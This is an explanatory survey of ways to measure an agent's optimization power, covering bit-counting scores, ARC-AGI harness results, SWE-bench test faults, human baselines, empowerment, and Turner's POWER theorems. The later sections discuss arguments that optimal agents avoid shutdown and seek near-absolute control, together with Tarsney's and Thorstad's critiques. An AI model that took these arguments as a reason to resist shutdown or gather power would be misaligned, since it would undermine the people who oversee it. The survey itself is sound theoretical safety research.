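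Another proposal counts only what the agent could have done. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Very few worlds are as good as the best one, so pressing the first button gets an enormous score, although it is no harder than pressing the second. If the measurer counts the two presses instead of the worlds, the better press scores 1 bit. Counting only the agent's options also removes many of the gambles from the space, because an agent that can bring about either of two outcomes can't necessarily bring about every mixture of them.

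The measurer then has to decide what counts as a single output. For an agent that types, it could be a keystroke, a command or a whole program, and each has a different number of alternatives. Repeated tasks raise the same question. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a machine that solves a puzzle with eight states and scores 3 bits. If someone scrambles the puzzle and the machine solves it again, its total rises to 6 bits, although it is no more powerful. The commenter suggests using the expected score per occasion, which stays at 3 bits as long as everyone agrees where one occasion ends.

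A more ambitious fix is to average over every problem that a computer program could generate. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* describes such a measure, in which a random program generates the agent's environment and rewards. Nobody can compute this average exactly, and whoever uses it must choose a probability for each program. The usual rule gives shorter programs more weight, but a program's length depends on the programming language.

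The choice of language can even reverse a ranking. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score when the same language defines both the agent and the measure. But for any number of steps, one can construct an environment that gives AIXI no reward during those steps and gives a rival the full reward at each one. If early rewards count most and the measure uses a language in which that environment has a very short program, the rival can score higher than AIXI.

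Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter, in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, put aside the agent and measure the problem. They define its difficulty as

D = min [ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p)], over every program p that solves the problem,

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. The program has to print a proof that its answer is right. Otherwise "print 1" would be a solution to every problem whose answer happens to be 1.

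The paper's example is to find the x between −1 and 1 that makes 3x² + x as large as possible, to within 0.001. The slope, 6x + 1, is zero only at x = −1/6, so the largest value must be there or at one end of the range. Comparing the three values gives x = 1. The range contains about 2,000 points spaced 0.001 apart, so counting gives the best one a score of 11 bits. At a precision of one millionth, the score would be 21 bits. But the proof is almost the same at either precision, so D hardly changes.

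The size of the space still puts an upper limit on D. If there are 2ᵐ candidates, a short program can try them all in roughly 2ᵐ steps, which adds about m to D. Storing the answer avoids the search, but a typical answer takes about m bits to store. D is well below this limit only if the problem has some structure that a program can use. D can therefore differ between the two 300-bit problems. Subtraction has a low D because a short program does it quickly, while D for the formula could be anything up to about 300.

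For a problem as small as the printer's, the choice of programming language could matter more than everything else in the formula, though Alpcan and colleagues consider it inessential. They leave open how to account for computing resources such as parallel processors, and how to estimate D in practice. D can also be low when no existing agent can solve the problem, because the minimum covers programs nobody has written yet. Running time has little effect on D, since a program that runs a thousand times longer adds only 10 bits.

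### What a test's rules allow

Tests of AI agents rarely define the set of possible solutions, but their rules determine which solutions an agent can use. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the aim and the controls by trying things. People can solve all the games, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). An agent's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. The harness, the software that connects the model to the games, controls what the model can remember from one turn to the next.

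In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on games that are not public. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these three:

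| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort the gap is 36 points, and it is wider at every lower setting. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points more in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter was also cheaper, at $17,332 against $26,098 for the maximum-effort runs.

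Both harnesses used the same games but differed in which strategies the model could carry out. A plan that depends on something the model worked out fifty turns earlier requires a record of it, and in the Standard harness that record had to be in the model's notes.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support its explanation.

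ARC Prize originally kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model, not the ingenuity of the people who built the software around it. The Decoder reported a test that supported this concern, in which Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on an already known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The concern applies less to the Provider Adapter, which keeps reasoning and condenses the history, because both are useful in any long task.

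This objection applies more strongly to software built specifically for these games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens and use it to plan. They report a score of 99% using two Claude models, without changing the models' weights. ARC Prize hasn't verified the result. When a game scored below 80, they also reran it with a second model and kept the better score, so the reruns could raise the overall score but not lower it.

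ARC Prize now publishes results for both of its harnesses. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Comparing scores across the two is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra's lead is 55 points instead of 92.

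The 62.7% figure is better for ranking models. But a safety team deciding whether to release Astra should pay more attention to the 99.9% figure, because any developer can turn on the features that the adapter uses.

### Correct answers that a test rejects

A test can also leave out solutions that ought to count. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. An agent passes if its changes to the code pass a set of automated tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these problems had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). For example, a test could require a function to have a name that the problem never mentions.

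OpenAI audited problems that were especially likely to have faults, so the same rate may not apply to the other 362. But the 82 faulty problems it found (59.4% of 138) make up about 16% of the whole set. If their tests rejected every correct solution, even a perfect programmer would score no more than about 84%. The faults also affect some agents more than others. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and an agent that remembers the expected fix can pass a test that rejects other correct fixes.

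## Choosing what the agent is compared with

A result has no score until the measurer compares it with something, even when everyone agrees on the ranking and the solution space. If one random try in a thousand would do at least as well as the agent, the agent scores about 10 bits compared with random tries. If half of all experts would do at least as well, the same result scores only 1 bit compared with experts.

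### Random choice, default actions and absence

The default distribution in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action. Another option is to assume that outcomes occur at random. A commenter on the post gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. Without the robot, the room would end up tidy with a probability of 1/2,048, so the robot scores 11 bits. Now suppose that the room holds ten objects, each of which belongs on a particular one of sixteen shelves, and that only the comparison changes:

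| What the measurer compares the robot with | Chance of a tidy room | Robot's score |
|---|---|---|
| Objects landing on random shelves | 1/2⁴⁰ | 40 bits |
| The robot running a crude factory routine | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| No robot, in an empty house | 1/2,048 | 11 bits |
| No robot, but a housemate who tidies half the time | 1/2 | 1 bit |

A baseline of random choice is easy to calculate, but it gives the agent credit for things that would have happened anyway. Another commenter imagines one outcome where the laws of physics hold and a vast number where they break in different ways. If all these outcomes are equally likely, any agent that prefers the laws to hold gets an enormous score for doing nothing.

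A default action suits a machine with an obvious idle setting, though someone still has to choose the default. Any driver who stays on the road around a bend gets credit for avoiding a crash if the default is to hold the wheel still, but much less credit if the default is to brake.

Comparing the agent with a world without it comes closest to measuring the difference the agent makes, so this comparison is the best fit for measuring power rather than capability. But the score then depends on who else is around, as the housemate example shows. The agent's absence may also be unrealistic, since a company that stops using one model will probably switch to another. Someone studying the effect of that decision should compare the two models.

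One reader of the post notes that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. A sensible default distribution has to reflect this, but anyone who can work out those probabilities has already mostly worked out how hard the goal is. The reader concludes that finding the default distribution is basically the whole problem.

Small probabilities are also hard to check. If the measurer lowers the estimated chance of the room becoming tidy without the robot from 1/2,048 to one in a million, the robot's score rises from 11 bits to 20. The measurer can test the estimate by leaving many untidy rooms without a robot. But even if 1,000 such rooms all stay untidy, the measurer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance is below about 3 in 1,000. That supports a score of at least 8.4 bits, and confirming 11 bits would take several thousand rooms.

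### Removing the agent from the world

Armstrong noticed a problem with saying that the same outcome can happen with and without the agent, because a complete description of the world includes whether the agent exists. The eight outcomes X0 to X7 that the measurer treats as equally likely by default are worlds without the agent, while the X6 that the agent brings about is a world with it. To score the result, the measurer has to match each world that contains the agent with one that is the same except for the agent's absence. But an agent that always reaches X6 would never allow X0, so it is unclear what a world with both X0 and the agent would be like.

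Armstrong suggests grouping detailed worlds into coarser categories, such as "tidy" and "untidy", which can describe the room whether or not it contains a robot. The measurer then has to decide which details to ignore. If the categories record only where the ten objects are, a robot that scratches the floor gets the same score as one that doesn't.

The measurer also has to know where the agent is before removing it. In Yudkowsky's airport example, suppose the friend drives through ten intersections with three possible turns at each, and only one route reaches the airport in time. Random turns would succeed once in 59,049 tries, so the friend scores 15.8 bits. But Yudkowsky doesn't expect random turns. If he is 95% sure that the friend will get there in time, the score based on his own beliefs is 0.07 bits. To get the higher score, he has to set aside his knowledge that the friend is a competent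 driver while keeping everything else he knows about the car and the roads, and he can only do that if he has already identified the friend as the agent.

This is a serious objection to using the formula to discover agents. It matters less to someone testing an AI model, who knows which program to switch off. The agent's boundary can still be unclear, though, and removing only the model gives a different comparison from removing both the model and its harness.

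Another objection is that the score depends on what the measurer knows about the agent. The score reflects how surprising a result is, and nothing the agent did would surprise someone with a complete model of it. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that learning how an agent works would therefore make it less of an optimizer, and that programmers who wrote an optimization algorithm could no longer call it an optimizer, because they know where it will end up.

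The reply is that the surprise is relative to a stated prior, here the default distribution, so the measurer doesn't have to believe that no optimizer is present. The robot's 11 bits are calculated from what would happen in the room without the robot, so reading its code doesn't change them. But the score would fall if the measurer learned that a housemate was on the way, and rise if they learned that the housemate had gone on holiday.

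The critic still found it odd to define something by how well a hypothesis predicts the world, since nobody would define an atom that way. The answer was that the formula measures the amount of optimization without defining it, just as length measures an object without defining what an object is. Another reader pointed out that length is a property of the object, while default probabilities seem to be someone's beliefs. The reply does refute the claim that full knowledge of the agent reduces its score to zero. But two people with different beliefs about the empty room will give the robot different scores, so anyone comparing those scores needs to see both priors.

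### Counting random tries

One alternative is to express the agent's result as a number of random tries. The measurer considers a process that generates N options at random and keeps the best, then asks which N would best explain the result.

Let q be the share of random options that are worse than the result. At the 99.9th percentile, q is 0.999. The chance that all N options fall below that point is qᴺ. Differentiating with respect to q gives the probability density for the best option landing exactly there, which is the likelihood of N:

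L(N) = N × qᴺ⁻¹.

For q = 0.999, the likelihood is 1 if N is 1, about 368 if N is 1,000, and about 0.45 if N is 10,000. With too few tries, such a good result is unlikely. With too many, the best option would probably have been better still. Setting the derivative of log L(N) to zero gives

N = −1 / ln q,

or about 1,000 tries. The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10, so for a single good result this method agrees with Yudkowsky's formula.

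A single result also gives only a rough estimate of N. Every N from 60 to 4,400, or about 6 to 12 bits, has at least a seventh of the likelihood of the best estimate.

With several results, the two methods can disagree sharply, because averaging bits gives a lot of weight to the agent's best results, while the best-of-N estimate drops steeply if the agent is unreliable. Suppose an agent gets two results at the 99.9th percentile and one at the median. Its average is about 7 bits, which suggests 128 tries. But the best of 128 random options would almost never be as poor as the median. Multiplying the likelihoods of the three results gives a best-fitting N of only about 4.

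This method still needs a default distribution, because the measurer has to decide where the random options come from. They could come from a simpler agent. For example, a new model's result might look like the best of twenty attempts by its predecessor. The numbers of attempts can't necessarily be multiplied across successive models, because the best of many attempts by a weak model may still differ in kind from what a strong one produces.

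### Recovering from a disturbance

Alex Flint, a researcher on AI and agency, defines an optimizing system without using a default distribution. He defines it as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from any point in a larger set of starting states, even when something disturbs it along the way.

His first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by minimizing (x² − 2)². It starts with a guess and repeatedly moves a small step downhill. With one choice of step size, a guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.33, 1.39 and 1.41. If someone changes the estimate to 1.8 mid-run, the next two values are 1.35 and 1.40, and the program still reaches the same answer. But if someone changes the estimate to −1, it ends up at −1.41 instead.

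People building a house also pass Flint's test, because if someone removes a wall overnight, they put it back. Billiard balls fail, because moving one while they are rolling changes where they all stop. The test also detects luck better than a score in bits does. If a random draw happens to reach X7 and someone moves the world back to X2, nothing returns it to X7.

Flint considers the whole system, including whatever does the optimizing, so nobody has to locate and remove an agent. A tree passes the test because it keeps growing after losing a branch, even though no separate part controls its growth. A ball in a valley passes too, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. Adding a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. But it creates new weaknesses, since changing a few bits of the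 robot's memory could disable it or make it push the ball uphill.

Critics of the definition found that it is too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. A metal bar counts as an optimizing system because its temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern. A program that finds a minimum in one pass by solving an equation doesn't count if it can't correct a changed value, although it optimizes in the ordinary sense. The choice of space also matters, because a measurer can add variables that the system always resets to zero, which makes the set of starting states as large as they like without enlarging the set of targets.

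Robustness is also hard to turn into one number. One system is clearly more robust than another if it recovers from everything the other does and more. But if one recovers only from lost files and the other only from false information, someone has to decide which disturbance matters more. The basic test is still practical for AI agents, since a tester could move a file or close a program halfway through a task and see whether the agent still finishes.

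### People as the reference class

Most readers of an AI score want to know how people would do on the same test. The ARC Prize Foundation's older tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, show how much the answer depends on which people the testers recruit and how they combine those people's scores. In both, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

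Two people originally checked the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Online workers averaged 64.2%, according to ARC Prize (2025) in the announcement of ARC-AGI-2. But in *H-ARC* (2024), about ten online workers attempted each task, and 98.8% of the training and evaluation tasks were solved by at least one of them. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7%, which is above the average worker and well below the two original testers. The comparison with the workers is rough, because they had public tasks and the model had hidden ones.

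For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation ran its own study, in which 407 participants worked alone at computers in 90-minute sessions (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). They came from many professions, and none of the background factors they reported, including programming and mathematics experience, was clearly related to their results. Between two and ten people tried each task in the final test.

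The human score on ARC-AGI-2 could be any of these figures:

| What the figure counts | Human score |
|---|---|
| Tasks that at least two people solved | 100% |
| Successful attempts at the final tasks, grouped by task | 75% |
| Successful attempts at the individual test grids in the final tasks | 66% |
| Successful attempts at all test grids, including those later dropped | 62% |
| Average of the human panel in ARC Prize's announcement | 60% |
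| Estimated average on the hidden tasks used to rank models | 53% or lower |

The last figure comes from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, which criticizes how the leaderboard presents human results. It estimates from a chart that about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried the average hidden task solved it. It also reports a score of 85% for Google's Gemini Deep Think, which is higher than every average in the table but lower than the 100%.

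The 60% and the 100% are compatible because the first describes an individual and the second a group. If nine people each have an independent 60% chance of solving a task, there is a 99.6% chance that at least two of them will solve it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) also explains that the foundation excluded any task that fewer than two people had solved, so the group was bound to score 100% on the rest. Some very hard tasks probably got through by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a task, there is still a 26% chance that at least two of nine participants will solve it.

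The 100% figure supports the claim that people without special training can solve these tasks, but not that a typical person would solve all of them. The critique's author knew of nobody who had solved every task in the hidden set. The average is the relevant figure for a company that wants to know whether a model would do better than a randomly chosen person.

#### Pay, time and practice

The average also depends on the participants' incentives. In the ARC-AGI-2 study, they received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each task they solved. The critique points out that participants could earn the most in their 90 minutes by skipping hard tasks quickly. Chollet and colleagues counted any view of a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who looked at a task for ten seconds and moved on would have lowered the average. People with a fixed set of tasks and no reason to hurry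 might have scored higher.

The critique also considers whether some tasks have several equally good answers, which would make success partly a matter of luck. ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks are ambiguous, and for this reason gives people and models two attempts at every task. But ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of the human failures, since a model later reached 85%, a score the critic hadn't thought possible.

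The payments also affect cost comparisons. ARC Prize put the human cost at $17 per task, including the fee for attending, but thought $2 to $5 was closer to what people need to be paid. A model that costs $10 per task is cheaper than a person by the first figure and more expensive by the second.

Other studies allowed more attempts or practice. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), online workers had three attempts at each test grid, after starting with two very simple tasks that they could try as often as they liked. Someone with a 50% chance on each independent attempt would succeed 75% of the time with two attempts and 88% with three. Practice is harder to match between people and machines. Participants in the ARC-AGI-2 study got a short tutorial on the interface, while developers can train a model on 1,000 public tasks.

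For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tried to make the conditions for people and models more alike. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people, who got the same information as the models and one attempt at each game. The claim that people can solve every game means that at least two people solved each one. But in the published results for the 25 public games, people solved the whole game in 145 of 342 plays (42%). All ten people who played one of the games solved it, while only two of fourteen solved another.

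A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 also depends directly on the human baseline. At first, the standard for each level was the number of actions that the second-best player needed. The foundation switched to the median player after finding that a lucky early choice could set a standard that later players could not match. It also raised the maximum score on a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would do less damage to an otherwise excellent result. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but an agent now gets 100% by matching the median player's efficiency rather than the second-best player's.

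#### What evaluators report

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, which they developed with advice from 23 experts. If a test has a human baseline, the report should describe:

- who the participants were and how the evaluators recruited them;
- how well they did, and how their test differed from the model's;
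- how the evaluators got them to perform, which includes matters such as pay and time.

A report without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues note that some developers say a model scores above the human average without making clear how expert those humans were, and that others leave out a human comparison even where it is highly relevant. In biology, the choice of comparison group could easily reverse a conclusion, since a model that does better than the average student may still do much worse than a specialist.

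A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), checked three reports on leading models from spring 2025 against the standard and found noticeable gaps. Three reports are a small sample, and developers may have improved their reporting since then. The standard covers only what evaluators disclose, so a report could meet every requirement even if the evaluation used a poor baseline.

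Many of the same requirements make sense for other kinds of test. ARC Prize's account of the ARC-AGI-2 study gives the length of the sessions, several measures of success and the participants' pay, but few details of how they were recruited. ARC Prize has since released the human results, so anyone who disagrees with its choice of baseline can calculate another.

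## Averaging over many goals

If we don't know an agent's goal, we can measure how well it could achieve each of many different goals and average the results. This fits a common view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives people power because it helps with most things they might want, and a person who is tied up has little power because they can achieve almost none of the goals they might have. But someone still has to decide how much weight each goal gets in the average.

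### POWER

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and colleagues turned this view into a formula they call POWER. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, chooses an action in each one, and gets a reward that depends on the state it is in. A reward function assigns a reward to every state, and each reward function represents a different goal. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1.

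For a given reward function R, let V*(s) be the total discounted reward of an agent that starts in state s and makes the best possible choices from then on. Then

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where the average is over a probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

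Suppose a robot can be shut down for good, in a first room, or in a second room. From the first room, it can stay where it is or move to the second room and stay there. The rewards for the three states are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A robot that is shut down gets the same reward at every step, 1/2 on average, so its POWER is 1/2. In the first room, the robot can choose the higher of two rewards, which averages 2/3, so its POWER there is 2/3. With a choice of k states, its POWER would be k/(k + 1).

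The ranking depends on the distribution:

| Distribution of rewards | POWER when shut down | POWER in the first room |
|---|---|---|
| All three independent, between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| The same, but both rooms always have equal rewards | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All independent, but the reward for shutdown is between 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Reward of 1 for shutdown and 0 for either room | 1 | 0 |

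POWER is also a poor measure of the agent's own skill. Its main definition scores a position by assuming the agent makes the best possible choices, so a skilled agent and an incompetent one have the same POWER in the same room. An appendix to the paper relaxes this assumption.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution, so their theorems compare states across many distributions. They start with any distribution and swap the rewards among the states in every possible way. In the last row of the table, the single reward could be in shutdown, the first room or the second room. Shutdown has more POWER in one of these cases, and the first room has more in the other two. The general theorem is that a state offering a copy of everything another state offers has at least as much POWER as that state under most of the swaps.

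This count depends on how the modeler divides the world into states. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of states that the agent can move among freely but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states with independent rewards, its POWER is 0.9, and the same theorems now imply that most goals favor going there.

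Thorstad argues that the theorems face a dilemma. A sophisticated agent would probably value all the sheep-counting states about equally, so their number shouldn't matter. But then modeling shutdown as a single state gives no reason to expect agents to avoid it. If the number of states does matter, developers could make an agent harmless by telling it about Dreamland. The first answer is more plausible. As the second row of the table shows, when several states always have the same reward, having more of them adds no POWER. But to know which rewards match, the measurer has to know something about the agent's goals, which the averaging was meant to avoid.

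### Options that power can't rank

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks how far we can rank power while assuming almost nothing about goals. He calls a set of probabilities for the final outcomes a lottery, and says an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

Some comparisons of power are easy. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same lottery it would get if it were destroyed, so survival gives it at least as much power as destruction. Free information can't reduce its power either, because the agent can ignore it. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to pick the first.

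But most real choices give up some options to gain others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict all of these choices. He makes only three assumptions about the agent's unknown utilities: they don't favor any outcome in advance, no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent must choose between two positions. In the first, it can remove one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

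| The agent's utilities | Remove one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

For an agent that Tarsney describes as "easy to please", only one outcome is bad. If it removes that outcome, it is certain of a good one. If it boosts a good outcome instead, it still has a 1/6 chance of the bad one. A "hard to please" agent wants only one outcome. Removing one of the others gives it a 1/3 chance of getting the outcome it wants, while boosting that outcome gives it a 1/2 chance.

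If we know which kind of agent it is, we can be sure what it will choose even if we have no idea which outcome is the odd one out. Strictly, each row breaks the rule against excluding patterns of utilities, but spreading a tiny probability over all the other patterns fixes this and leaves the choice almost certain. A complete ranking would have to put one position ahead or call them equal, and in every case its prediction would be wrong for at least one kind of agent.

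Removing is better exactly when the two middle outcomes have a higher combined value than the best and worst outcomes. Tarsney's three assumptions don't determine whether they do.

Averages don't distinguish the two positions here, although the two kinds of agent have clear and opposite preferences between them. With four outcomes there are 16 events, and the highest probability the agent can give each one averages 31/48 in both positions. The expected utilities are also equal, at 0.6, if the four utilities are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

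Despite the proof, anyone can still choose a distribution of goals and report a number, but the number depends on that distribution. Ignorance about the agent's goals isn't enough to determine which distribution to use.

#### Near-absolute power

Rankings are more informative when an agent could gain almost complete control. Absolute power means being able to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent that maximizes expected utility would prefer another position. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Suppose a third position lets the agent make any one outcome 97% likely and leaves 1% for each of the others. It is worth 0.99 to the easy-to-please agent and 0.97 to the other. The easy-to-please agent still does slightly better by removing the bad outcome. But if utilities run from 0 to 1, no agent can lose more than 0.03 by choosing the third position, and the hard-to-please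 agent gains 0.47 compared with boosting.

Tarsney concludes that power-seeking is easier to predict in agents with a good chance of such control than in agents surrounded by strong rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Absolute power in his sense also needn't reduce anyone else's power. If friends ordering a pizza would all go along with whatever any one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings.

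#### What a power ranking predicts

Some philosophers doubt that much about behavior follows from these results. Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, objects that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, then the claim that power is useful is true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his simplest theorems, though elementary, have consequences. For example, an agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that expands its options in every direction.

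Thorstad objects to what people infer from such theorems about AI taking power from humanity. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He also argues that an agent that values shutdown most gains the most POWER by shutting down, and that rewards aren't shuffled at random, because developers choose them. Most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would favor mugging, insulting or murdering an old lady over helping her, but that doesn't give us reason to expect decent people to do those things.

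Thorstad also reports that Gallow found only a few things that agents tend to pursue when we assume little about their designers: keeping options open, keeping their current goals and leaving less to chance. Gallow adds that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

POWER can still be valid as a description of a position. But these criticisms show that it can't be used to predict what an agent will do unless the distribution of goals resembles the one that training produces, which the theorems don't specify.

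### Universal intelligence

POWER varies the goal but keeps the world fixed. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, the average over program-generated environments, varies both. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define the intelligence of a policy, a rule that chooses each action from everything that has happened so far, as

Υ(π) = the sum of w(ν) × V(π, ν) over all environments ν,

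where V(π, ν) is the discounted reward that policy π earns in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight w(ν) is usually 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

In the theory, a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, takes the place of the programming language. For pure prediction, changing machines adds only a fixed number of mistakes, because translating programs from one machine to another adds only a fixed number of bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, can have no such guarantee. Someone predicting a sequence sees the right answer after every guess, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it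 wrongly believes that an action would be disastrous, it may never try that action and discover its mistake.

Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can score near zero when the measure uses an unfavorable machine. They construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If the machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

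A similar trick makes almost any policy look good. For any policy that a computer could carry out, such as doing nothing, one can construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. If the reference machine puts enough weight on this environment, departing from the policy is hardly ever worthwhile. Doing nothing can then score arbitrarily close to the highest score that any policy gets on that machine.

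Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. A 2010 attempt weighted machines by how short a program each needs to simulate the others, but no stable set of weights exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that can simulate a standard machine with a short program, and that the standard machine can simulate with a short program too, but the choice of standard machine is then just as arbitrary. The limit on program length would also have to be very tight. Ordinary programs need at most ten extra bits to run on one of Leike and Hutter's rigged machines, yet AIXI on that machine abandons the favored policy only if it expects the policy to earn less than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

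The measurer also needs weights. One could try to compare policies without them by calling a policy better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy is better than any other in this sense, because every policy has some environment in which it does better than its rival.

Averaging over a narrower set of environments is often more useful. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, even though Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Someone buying a driving system should give nearly all the weight to its performance on roads.

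In 2011, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a measure that doesn't use weights. A predictor tries to guess each binary digit that an opponent chooses, while the opponent tries to be unpredictable. Hibbard sorts opponents into levels by how quickly their running time grows. The score is the highest level at which the predictor eventually learns to predict every opponent. The levels come from one particular numbered list of functions. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) calls this method "somewhat arbitrary" and describes several other ways to measure growth, each of which produces a different scale or classification. On any ordinary model of computation, no program can calculate Hibbard's original score for every predictor.

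### Empowerment

Another approach leaves out rewards and asks how much an agent's actions affect what happens later. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 as the most information that an agent's actions can carry about later states:

empowerment = the maximum of I(action; later state),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If eight buttons lead to eight different states, empowerment is 3 bits. If the buttons lead to only two different states, it is 1 bit, and if they all have the same random effect, it is 0.

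*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models. The paper replaces the maximum with the agent's actual behavior. The resulting measure, effective empowerment, is the information that an action carries about the state a random number of steps later, averaged over the states the agent visits.

With this change, the score depends on the choice of goals again. Suppose an agent always goes through whichever of two doors its instructions name. If the instructions name each door half the time, its actions carry 1 bit. If they name the left door nine times out of ten, its actions carry 0.47 bits, and if they always name the left door, 0 bits, although the agent never makes a mistake. Song and colleagues use goals only to produce varied behavior, and their estimator doesn't take the goals or the rewards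 as input, but the mix of goals still affects what the agent does and therefore its score. The theory that connects effective empowerment to performance also assumes that rewards are spread evenly across states.

#### Estimating it from text

The simplest way to estimate empowerment is to count how often each action leads to each state. This fails with text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state, but a program that counts strings would count them as two. Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, first converts each observation and action into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then trains one network to identify which later observation actually followed the current one, and a second network that does the same but is also given the action. The difference between their scores estimates how much the action matters.

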